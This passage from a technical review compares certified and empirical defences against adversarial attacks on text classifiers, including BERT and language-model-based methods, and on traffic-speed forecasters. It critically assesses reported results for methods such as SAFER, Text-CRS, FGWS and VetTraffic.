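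These proofs hold only for the listed replacements. Jia and colleagues took their replacements from the genetic attack, which often changes the meaning of a text. They tightened the rules somewhat, but the classifier probably still has to ignore some real changes in meaning. They also considered giving all linked synonyms the same embedding, which would make the proof trivial. But chains of synonyms joined 19,122 of the 50,000 words into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

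### Why the bounds loosen in deep transformers

Interval bounds treat the values in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose two values both equal the score in the example above, which lies between 0.1 and 1.2, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the bounds give a range from −1.1 to 1.1. If each layer doubled the width of the ranges, they would be 4,096 times as wide after the 12 layers of base BERT.

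Attention loosens interval bounds further because it multiplies uncertain values. If two values each lie between 1 and 2, their product lies between 1 and 4, a range three times as wide. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds were too loose to give any result for BERT.

Huang and colleagues used interval methods to certify a character-level network against typos that left the length of the text unchanged. Goyal and colleagues therefore overstate another limitation when they say these methods do not apply to models that read characters or word pieces. But with word pieces, a synonym may split into more pieces than the original word, and then the positions in the two texts no longer match.

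### Votes over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so its depth doesn't matter. For an image, the defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies, classifies each one and returns the most common label. An attacker who changes the image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so only a limited share of the votes can change. The label is safe if the length of the attacker's change (the square root of the sum of squares) is less than

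$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two labels. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, this radius covers a shift of about 3/255 in every value, which is less than half the usual budget.

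The defender can only estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the proof comes with a confidence level. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) classifies 100,000 copies of each text to reach 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, that sample certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ.

### Swapping and hiding words

*SAFER* (2020), a text method unrelated to the traffic method SAFER-predictor, makes its copies by replacing words with random synonyms. The proof depends on how much the synonym lists overlap. Suppose "good" and "decent" each have ten equally likely replacements, eight of them shared. If the attacker swaps one word for the other, 80% of the copies are as likely as before, so at most 20% of the vote can change. Two such swaps can change at most 36% of it.

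A drawback of the overlap is that it can link words with unrelated meanings. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER's clean accuracy dropped from 96% to 82% as its robustness rose. The paper proposes an alternative, CISS, which combines interval bounds with Gaussian noise. CISS certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, about seven percentage points more than the next-best method on each.

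RanMASK makes many copies of a text, hides random words in each instead of replacing them, and takes a majority vote of the classifier's labels. Suppose a news item has 43 words and each copy shows only four of them. If the attacker changes two words, 82% of the copies show neither, so at most 18% of the votes can change. If the correct label starts with 85% of the vote, it keeps its majority even after four changed words, whatever the new words are. However, the classifier has to recognise the topic from only four words.

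Li and colleagues' warning about voting applies only to accuracy measured with attacks. A certificate holds however well the attacker searches.

### Four kinds of change in Text-CRS

SAFER, RanMASK and CISS certify only against word substitution. Zhang and colleagues treat a text as a list of embeddings plus a list of positions, which lets them handle three more kinds of change. Each has its own kind of noise:

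- **Substitution.** The noise favours close synonyms over distant ones. The radius counts how far down its synonym list each replacement is. For a 50-word text, a radius of 200 covers replacing every word with any of its four closest synonyms.
- **Reordering.** The noise shuffles words within groups, and the radius adds up how many places each word moves.
- **Insertion.** The noise shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings, where the image formula applies.
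- **Deletion.** The noise shuffles the text and blanks out random words. The radius counts deleted words.

The table gives certified accuracy for BERT at the lowest noise level. The SAFER and CISS columns are for substitution.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS: substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 93.68% | 92.0% | 85.6% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
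| Amazon reviews | 94.35% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 91.52% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

Some certified figures are higher than ordinary accuracy, probably because Zhang and colleagues certified a sample of only 500 texts per dataset. More seriously, they give no radius for these results. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, so the table probably includes texts whose radius is too small to cover even one changed word. More noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy. For substitution on IMDB, Text-CRS's certified accuracy fell from 89.6% at the lowest noise level to 78.8% at the highest, where CISS reached 84.0%. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that Text-CRS was more accurate in every setting.

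The high figures for reordering are also less impressive than they look. At the highest noise level, the method shuffles the entire text before each vote, so the classifier is immune to reordering because it cannot use word order at all. This matters little for recognising topics, but it means the classifier cannot distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good".

Zhang and colleagues also certified texts that had already fooled an undefended model. Text-CRS averaged 81.7% certified accuracy across five attacks, which they describe as a 64% improvement over earlier methods. Nearly all of that improvement comes from counting SAFER as zero on the four attacks it cannot certify. On TextFooler, the one attack both methods cover, Text-CRS averaged 88.0% and SAFER 86.5%.

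### Certifying language models as classifiers

Recent work applies smoothing to large language models, which are too deep for simple interval bounds. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, in text classification, the correct label remains the answer if its smoothed probability stays at 0.5 or higher for every permitted change to the text. The paper's method, DiffTextPure, repairs the noisy text before passing it to the model.

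*CluCERT* (2025) masks random words, fills the gaps with similar ones and takes a vote. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes words at random, at an adaptable rate. A fixed rate that suits long texts can remove too much from short ones. Deleting 90% of the words, for example, leaves about 88 in an 885-word article but only one in a ten-word message.

Computation is a serious obstacle for all such methods. A language model that takes a tenth of a second per copy would need nearly three hours to process the 100,000 copies that Zhang and colleagues use for a single text.

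### When the output is a number

A forecast is a number rather than a class label, so a certificate has to limit how far an attack can move it. Interval bounds do this directly. In the one-layer example, they guarantee that the score stays between 0.1 and 1.2.

With smoothing, the defender can average the forecasts for many noisy copies:

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\epsilon)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x+\epsilon_i)$$

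*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to models that predict movement, and notes that the original model needs no retraining. But a few extreme forecasts can shift an average a lot. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes a version that uses the median instead.

The reasoning behind the image radius also limits how far an attacker can move the median. If the attacker's change has length 0.5σ, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original noisy forecasts. If those percentiles are 59 and 63 miles per hour, the smoothed forecast must stay between those speeds. For a change of 2σ, the range extends from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, which rules out very little.

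Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, centre their certificate on the model's own prediction so they can compute it at test time. This would suit traffic, where nobody knows the true speed when the forecast is made. They also use the gradient of the smoothed model, which measures how sensitive the output is near a particular input. On a task with rotated handwritten digits, this gave much tighter certificates than the best earlier method.

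### Forecasts with probabilities

Many forecasters predict a range of values with probabilities attached. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, measure how far such a forecast moves by the average gap between matching percentiles, called the Wasserstein distance, $W_1$. If the low, middle and high estimates change from 50, 60 and 70 to 52, 63 and 71, the average gap is 2. For very small changes δ to the input, they prove that

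$$\frac{W_1(G_x,\, G_{x+\delta})}{\|\delta\|_2} \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(G_x(r))\right)dr$$

$G_x(r)$ is the smoothed forecast's probability of a value no higher than *r*, and φ is the height of the bell curve. If the forecast is bell-shaped with standard deviation *s*, the right side is *s*/σ. With *s* = 4 and σ = 5 miles per hour, a small change of length 1 moves the forecast by at most about 0.8. Yoon and colleagues also prove a looser limit for larger changes, which holds if extreme forecasts are rare enough.

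Their experiments measured errors under attack but did not compute these limits. One dataset contains the hourly occupancy of San Francisco road lanes, and the forecaster, DeepAR, predicts each lane separately. The table gives the error in forecasts made 24 hours ahead, as a percentage of the true values. The smaller attack could change all 96 past readings by about 6%, and the larger one by about 10%.

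| Defence | No attack | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 30.9% | 43.5% |
| Smoothing | 22.9% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Training on noisy data | 17.9% | 27.9% | 37.8% |
| Both | 21.3% | 27.2% | 34.8% |

Smoothing alone raised the clean error by a quarter but lowered the error under the larger attack by only about a tenth. Training on noisy data did slightly better under attack without making clean forecasts worse, but it provides no proof. For the larger attack, the *s*/σ formula would allow the forecast to move by twice its standard deviation, so the guarantee would also be weak.

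Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, extended smoothing to forecasters that use several series together. An attacker can then disturb the forecast for one lane by altering readings from others. They prove that

$$\sup_{r}\left|G(r) - G_{\delta}(r)\right| \le \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|$$

The left side is the largest change in any of the forecast's cumulative probabilities, and *d* is the number of series. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee once the change to the input reaches a length of σ/√*d*. With the ten series and σ = 0.1 used in the experiments, a 3% change to a single reading reaches that length.

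The factor √*d* makes the limit looser than necessary. Yoon and colleagues' proof method gives a factor of 0.4 for any number of series, which would raise the threshold to 2.5σ, or a 25% change to one reading. That is still small compared with the attacks in the experiments, which could change each reading by half of the largest past value.

Liu and colleagues also tested the defences on ten San Francisco lanes. They scored the whole range of forecasts with a quantile loss, where lower is better. When the attacker could alter seven other lanes, the loss was 0.362 with no defence, 0.354 with smoothing and 0.178 with a form of adversarial training, which provides no certificate.

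### Road networks

No one appears to have published a certificate that gives a usable limit for each forecast from a road-network forecaster. The San Francisco experiments did not use a road graph. Liu, Liu and Jiang's theorem covers graph forecasters, but its limit is far too loose to be usable. The error limit for SAFER-predictor applies only to certain levels of noise.

Gaussian smoothing would work poorly against realistic traffic attacks. Lowering all 12 readings at five sensors by 10 miles per hour is a change of length 10 × √60, or about 77. To keep the median between the 31st and 69th percentiles, the defender would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 155 miles per hour, which would obscure the real speeds.

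Random masking may be a better fit, because its guarantee limits only the number of false sensors, not the size of their errors. If each copy of the PEMS-BAY input used a random 16 of the 325 sensors, and five sensors were false, about 78% of the copies would contain none of the false ones. The median forecast would then stay between the 28th and 72nd percentiles of the forecasts made without false readings, however extreme those readings were. However, a forecaster with 16 sensors for the whole Bay Area might be little better than the historical average.

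## Detecting and correcting altered inputs

Hiding sensors at random discards mostly genuine readings. A defender who could tell which inputs were false would need to discount only those. Detection has worked poorly for images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they examined. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attack was not designed to evade it, but an attack designed to evade it succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion.

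Text and traffic data give a defender more to check than pixels do. Words have standard spellings and known synonyms, and speeds at neighbouring sensors tend to rise and fall together. But an attacker can study the same regularities, so adaptive attacks are again the most useful tests.

### Correcting spelling before classification

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts a spelling corrector in front of the classifier. The corrector is a recurrent network that represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. It also uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word.

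The corrector has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so it needs a rule for words outside it. Pruthi and colleagues tried leaving these words unchanged, passing them to a second corrector with a larger vocabulary, and replacing them with the neutral word "a".

Their adaptive attack tried every permitted single-character edit and ran each result through the corrector and classifier together. For two edits, it kept the most promising first edit and then tried every permitted second edit. The table gives BERT's accuracy on short film reviews.

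| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Corrector, unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Corrector, then second corrector | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Corrector, unknown words become "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The most accurate corrector did not give the best protection. Adding the second corrector left 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% when unknown words became "a". Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, the share of an attacker's edits that produce different inputs for the classifier, which was 14.7% with the second corrector and 11.3% with "a". If a hundred misspellings of a word all become "a", the attacker has one option instead of a hundred.

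The rule lowers accuracy where unusual words matter. In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89% to 84% because the rule removed some correctly spelled names.

A spammer can make more than one or two typos. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allowed one typo in every word, which gives "the movie was miserable" more than 431 million versions. Against this attack, BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector averaged only 35.3% accuracy across six tasks, even though the attack tried a tiny fraction of the versions.

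Jones and colleagues limit the attacker's options much further. They sort 100,000 common words into groups and replace every word with the most common member of its group. "Aut" could be a typo for "at" or "aunt", but that makes no difference if both words are in the same group. Bigger groups give more protection but erase more distinctions between words.

Most sentences then have only a few possible encoded versions, however many typos the attacker could make, so the defender can check them all. Average accuracy was guaranteed to be 71.3% against every permitted combination of typos, but accuracy on unaltered text fell from 86.2% to 76.1%. The guarantee holds only if the attacker leaves the first and last letters of each word unchanged, which a real spammer has no reason to do.

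### Replacing rare words

Spelling correction doesn't catch correctly spelled synonyms, but Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, noticed that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews, the replaced words typically appeared about 1,000 times in the training data, and their substitutes about 80 times.

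Their method, FGWS, reverses this. It replaces each word rarer than a set threshold with its most common synonym, then compares the classifier's confidence before and after. It flags the text if

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

where $y$ is the label that the classifier gave the text $X$ as received, $X'$ is the text after the replacements, and γ is a threshold that controls false alarms.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed the two substituted words back to "smart" and "sweet", and the classifier labelled the result positive with 99.9% confidence.

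The table gives results for RoBERTa.

| Data and attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after replacement | Altered texts caught | Genuine texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, genetic | 47.7% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 41.0% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 9.3% |
| Short reviews, genetic | 40.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 11.4% |
| Short reviews, PWWS | 57.4% | 78.2% | 65.6% | 11.4% |

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If an attacker altered 100 of 10,000 reviews, then at the rates for PWWS on IMDB, FGWS would catch 76 of them but also flag about 920 genuine reviews, so only one flagged review in thirteen would be an attack. Using FGWS to correct reviews instead of flagging them avoids much of this problem, because its replacements changed RoBERTa's accuracy on genuine IMDB reviews by only 0.2 percentage points.

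The attacks in the table were not designed to evade FGWS. An attacker could try to evade it by using only substitutes that are as common as the words they replace. Mozes and colleagues tried this briefly and found that it made the attacks much weaker, because fewer substitutes were available. They did not establish whether FGWS would catch the attacks that still worked.

In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) ran a stricter test in which the attacker could target the detector as well as the classifier. They report that their own detector outperformed FGWS, both in this test and when the attacker did not know about the detectors.

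Their detector makes 25 copies of a text, swaps 60% to 80% of the eligible words in each for random synonyms, and adds up the classifier's scores. It flags the text if the total favours a different label from the original one. The idea came from a test on news items that TextFooler had altered. Hiding 40% of the words at random corrected the label of about half of them, while accuracy on unaltered items stayed above 90%. An attack like TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so its swaps are often only just enough to change the label, and altering a few of them can restore it.

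### One code for a group of synonyms

Before Jones and colleagues grouped typos, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) did something similar with synonyms in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*. Their method assigns each word in the dictionary a code, starting with the most common word and ending with the rarest. A word with no code yet takes the code of its closest synonym that has one, or becomes its own code if none does. The method then gives the same code to any of the word's synonyms still without one. If "film" comes first, "movie" and "picture" might both turn into "film". The classifier trains on encoded texts, and every new text goes through the same encoder.

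This raised a recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack from 2.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%. BERT's accuracy under the same attack rose from 40.7% to 89.3%.

The attacks ran against the defended model, but they took their synonyms from the same embeddings as the encoder, so the encoder would have removed most of their swaps before they reached the classifier. BERT scored exactly 89.3% under three different attacks, which suggests that hardly any swaps got through. An attacker with another thesaurus could get more swaps through, as the benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues showed for a defence trained on synonym hulls. Even with the same embeddings, some pairs of synonyms get different codes, because the method avoids the long chains that had put "good" and "terrible" in one group for Jia and colleagues.

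An attacker can also design inputs against a fixed code. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, instead replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms, both during training and whenever the model classifies a text. A recurrent network's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack rose from 26.3% to 82.2%.

Wang and Wang conclude that random substitution beats fixed codes, but they copied the figures for fixed codes from the earlier paper. Their undefended network scored 26.3% under PWWS, while the earlier paper's scored 2.2%, so their attack was probably weaker.

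Wang and Wang's attacks queried the defended model, which makes them partly adaptive. But PWWS evaluates a swap by how much the score changes, and the score also changes when the defence picks different synonyms. An attacker could cancel much of this noise by sending each text several times and averaging the scores. Wang and Wang do not describe such an attack, so some of the protection may come from noise disrupting the search for effective swaps.

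### Language models as cleaners

Unlike a synonym table, a language model can suggest replacement words that fit the whole sentence. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, traces this approach to a method that hides some of the words and has a masked language model fill them in. A later method, DiffuseDef, cleans the classifier's internal values instead of the words. It adds random noise to them, removes the noise in several steps with a trained network, and combines the results of several runs.

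Other detection methods use language models. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines gradients with a masked language model. According to the paper, FGWS suits only attacks on whole words. *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses replaced-token detection, in which a model learns to spot words that another model has swapped in.

*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) prompts a general reasoning model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, to look for suspicious characters, words, sentence structure and shifts in meaning, then write a cleaned text and explain the changes. GPT-3.5-turbo classifies the cleaned text. Across three tasks, cleaning lowered the average success rate of one attack from 37.3% to 24.2%, and of a stronger version from 42.9% to 24.3%. On IMDB, the success rate fell from 38.7% to 30.1%.

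These gains are modest, and Guan and colleagues built the attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo alone, without taking the cleaner into account. They also do not report how often the cleaner rewrites genuine texts.

In one example, a film review praises a "touching movie", complains about the ending, and finishes with "except for that, I hate the movie". The cleaner changed "hate" to "love". This was correct, because the attack had inserted "hate", but the cleaner had in effect classified the review as positive and then edited the text to match. It could make the same kind of edit to a genuine review with an unexpected last line.

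### VetTraffic

A traffic operator has no dictionary of correct readings, but can compare each sensor with the road on either side of it. Zhang builds a defence on this comparison, VetTraffic. For the readings *X*, it calculates two sets of gaps, or residuals:

$$r_{\mathrm{out}} = X - P_{\mathrm{out}}X, \qquad r_{\mathrm{in}} = X - P_{\mathrm{in}}X$$

$P_{\mathrm{out}}X$ contains the weighted average reading just downstream of each sensor, and $P_{\mathrm{in}}X$ the average just upstream.

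Suppose a sensor reports 30 miles per hour. In a real jam, traffic queues back from the bottleneck, so speeds might be 28 upstream and 60 downstream. The sensor's reading would then differ from its neighbours' by +2 and −30. If an attacker has falsified only this sensor and traffic is moving at 62 on both sides, both differences are −32. A single average over all the neighbours would make the two cases harder to tell apart.

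A small graph network, the detector, uses these gaps and a measure of how abruptly each sensor's speed readings change to give every sensor a suspicion score *s* between 0 and 1.

The text methods correct a suspicious word by replacing it. The equivalent for traffic would be to replace a suspicious reading with the average of its neighbours. Zhang argues against this, because it discards the original reading, and because the average is no better if the attacker has altered the neighbours too. VetTraffic keeps the reading and uses a second small network, the adapter, to adjust it:

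$$X_{\mathrm{aug}} = X + \mathrm{adapter}\left([X,\, s,\, PX,\, r_{\mathrm{out}},\, r_{\mathrm{in}}]\right)$$

Here *PX* is the average over all neighbours. The adapter's output starts at zero, so at first the system makes the same forecasts as it would without the adapter.

The forecaster has already had adversarial training on the attack that imitates congestion, and its parameters stay frozen while only the detector and adapter learn. Each training step runs a new attack through the whole system and labels the altered sensors. The detector and adapter learn to keep forecasts accurate on both genuine and altered readings, to flag the altered sensors, and to leave genuine ones alone. Zhang keeps the version with the lowest error under attack on separate validation data.

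### Results against imitated congestion

Zhang compared VetTraffic with RDAT (trained on norm-bounded attacks), adversarial training on the imitation attack itself ("same-attack training"), and no defence. The attacker had full access to each system and computed gradients through all of it. The table gives the MAE at the five target sensors, in miles per hour for METR-LA and PEMS-BAY and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4. In the last two columns, the attack could reach sensors two links from the corridor instead of one, farther than in training.

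| Forecaster and data | No defence | RDAT | Same-attack training | VetTraffic | Wider attack: same-attack training | Wider attack: VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 13.2 |
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 | 29.5 | 27.2 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 25.6 | 22.3 |
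| STGCN, METR-LA | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 | 21.7 |
| DCRNN, PEMS-BAY | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 31.4 | 26.3 |
| DCRNN, METR-LA | 41.2 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 23.2 |
| DCRNN, PeMS-D4 | 102.5 | 74.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 42.0 | 35.8 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 21.0 | 15.6 |
| STTN, METR-LA | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
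| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| STAGGCN, PEMS-BAY | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 | 40.4 | 33.2 |
| STAGGCN, METR-LA | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 | 61.5 | 52.3 |
| STAGGCN, PeMS-D4 | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 | 34.4 | 34.1 |

Zhang slightly overstates RDAT's weakness against this attack by calling it nearly useless. RDAT increased the error in five of the 15 cases and reduced it by less than 10% in another five. In the remaining five, all with DCRNN or STTN, it cut the error by 14% to 63%. For STTN on PeMS-D4, its error of 13.6 was lower than VetTraffic's 17.2. But RDAT gave far less protection here than Liu, Zhang and Liu measured against norm-bounded attacks, so a forecaster that resists one kind of false reading may have little resistance to another.

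Zhang attributes this to the shape of the attack. Imitated congestion is believable, so a forecaster that learns to ignore it must also learn to ignore real jams. The number of sensors altered and the size of the changes may matter as much. RDAT trains on limited changes to 10% of the sensors, so an altered sensor usually has unaltered neighbours. The imitation attack alters the corridor and its direct neighbours, with no limit on the size of a change. A norm-bounded attack on the same sensors would help separate the two explanations, but Zhang does not report one.

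Same-attack training accounts for most of the improvement. It cut the undefended error by a median of 55%, and VetTraffic cut the remaining error by a median of 12%. VetTraffic did better in 13 of the 15 cases. On METR-LA, it tied for STGCN and did slightly worse for STTN. (Zhang's text gives the largest gain as 6.7, but the table contains one of 9.3, for STAGGCN on METR-LA.) In two of the 13 cases, STTN and STAGGCN on PeMS-D4, VetTraffic was better by less than half a vehicle. Zhang gives the variation between runs for only three cases, so these two differences could easily be due to chance.

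Even with VetTraffic, forecasts on the attacked corridor were poor. Errors on the two speed datasets ranged from 5.6 to 50 miles per hour, all higher than the error from predicting the historical average. The comparison is rough because the historical-average error covers the whole network, but an operator who knew that a corridor was under attack would probably do better to ignore its current readings.

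### Wider attacks and simpler detectors

Zhang argues that detection works better against unfamiliar attacks because the detector learns what violates traffic physics, not how to counter one attack. Zhang tested this by letting the attack spread farther from the corridor. Each cell gives the error with same-attack training, then with VetTraffic.

| Reach of the attack | Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | STGCN, PEMS-BAY | Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 |
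|---|---|---|---|
| One link (as in training) | 14.4; 11.7 | 13.7; 12.6 | 36.7; 32.0 |
| Two links | 16.1; 13.2 | 25.6; 22.3 | 38.1; 33.1 |
| Three links | 18.8; 15.3 | 34.8; 32.8 | 43.2; 37.0 |

VetTraffic stayed ahead throughout, and its lead grew with Graph WaveNet. With STGCN, the lead grew from 1.1 to 3.3 miles per hour and then shrank to 2.0. More importantly, VetTraffic's error on STGCN rose from 12.6 to 32.8, almost as steeply as the error with same-attack training. The test used the same attack with more sensors rather than a new kind of attack. On norm-bounded attacks, Zhang says only that the defences tied.

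On PEMS-BAY with Graph WaveNet, the full system lowered the error from 14.2 to 11.8, while a version whose detector did not use the physical gaps lowered it only to 13.8. On PeMS-D4, the version without the gaps did slightly better than the full one, with an error of 31.2 compared with 32.1. Since that version's detector makes no use of traffic physics, some of the benefit may come simply from adding two more networks and training them against the attack. An adapter with no detector would be a useful control, but Zhang's comparison does not include one.

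### An attacker who knows the detector

Carlini and Wagner's attacks on image detectors succeeded because they targeted the detector as well as the classifier. Zhang ran a similar test, giving the attack an extra term that lowers the suspicion score. On PEMS-BAY with Graph WaveNet, this raised VetTraffic's error from 11.9 to 13.6.

Zhang describes this as a small gain for the attacker, and it is small compared with the undefended error of 41.1. But same-attack training alone had an error of 14.2 in this test, so the detector's advantage over it shrank from 2.3 miles per hour to 0.6. Zhang tested only one forecaster and one dataset, so it is unclear whether VetTraffic would keep its lead elsewhere, especially where that lead was already small.

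The attack may also have stopped too early. In a separate test, VetTraffic's error rose steadily from 5.1 after 10 attack steps to 23.8 after 80. Zhang reasonably takes this as evidence against gradient masking, since following the gradients kept increasing the error. But the main tests used 40 steps, so they probably understate the error an attacker could cause with more. There are no matching figures for same-attack training, which might have deteriorated just as much.

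### Mild attacks and real slowdowns

VetTraffic looks more useful against the milder attack on the freeway corridor. That attack had lowered the undefended forecast to 31 miles per hour when the true speed was 68.1. Same-attack training raised the forecast to 53.9, and VetTraffic raised it to 60.3. Over five miles, the false delay is about 70 seconds with same-attack training and 35 seconds with VetTraffic. The shorter delay is much less likely to make a navigation service choose another route.

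The detector's suspicion score for the corridor jumped from 0 to 1. Zhang attributes this to readings that were well below the level expected from the sensors upstream and downstream, and that changed too smoothly over time. The smoothness is a side effect of the attack's penalty on abrupt changes. An attacker could add some ordinary-looking fluctuation, but the gap between these readings and those from neighbouring sensors would remain.

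Zhang also tested the detector on the slowest quarter of the genuine data, to check that it did not react to every slowdown. It flagged none of these readings, but 62% to 100% of those under attack. This false-alarm rate is much lower than FGWS's on film reviews, and it answers part of Zhang's own objection to adversarial training, that a model cannot reject a fake jam without also rejecting real ones.

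However, the slowest quarter of traffic data is probably mostly ordinary rush hours, when whole stretches of road slow down together. A crash that suddenly stops traffic at one point would produce larger gaps between neighbouring sensors, closer to what the detector looks for. Zhang acknowledges that the detector could flag a real event like this, and the test results do not separate out sudden incidents. If VetTraffic discounted those readings, its forecasts would be slow to reflect a crash, when drivers most need a warning.
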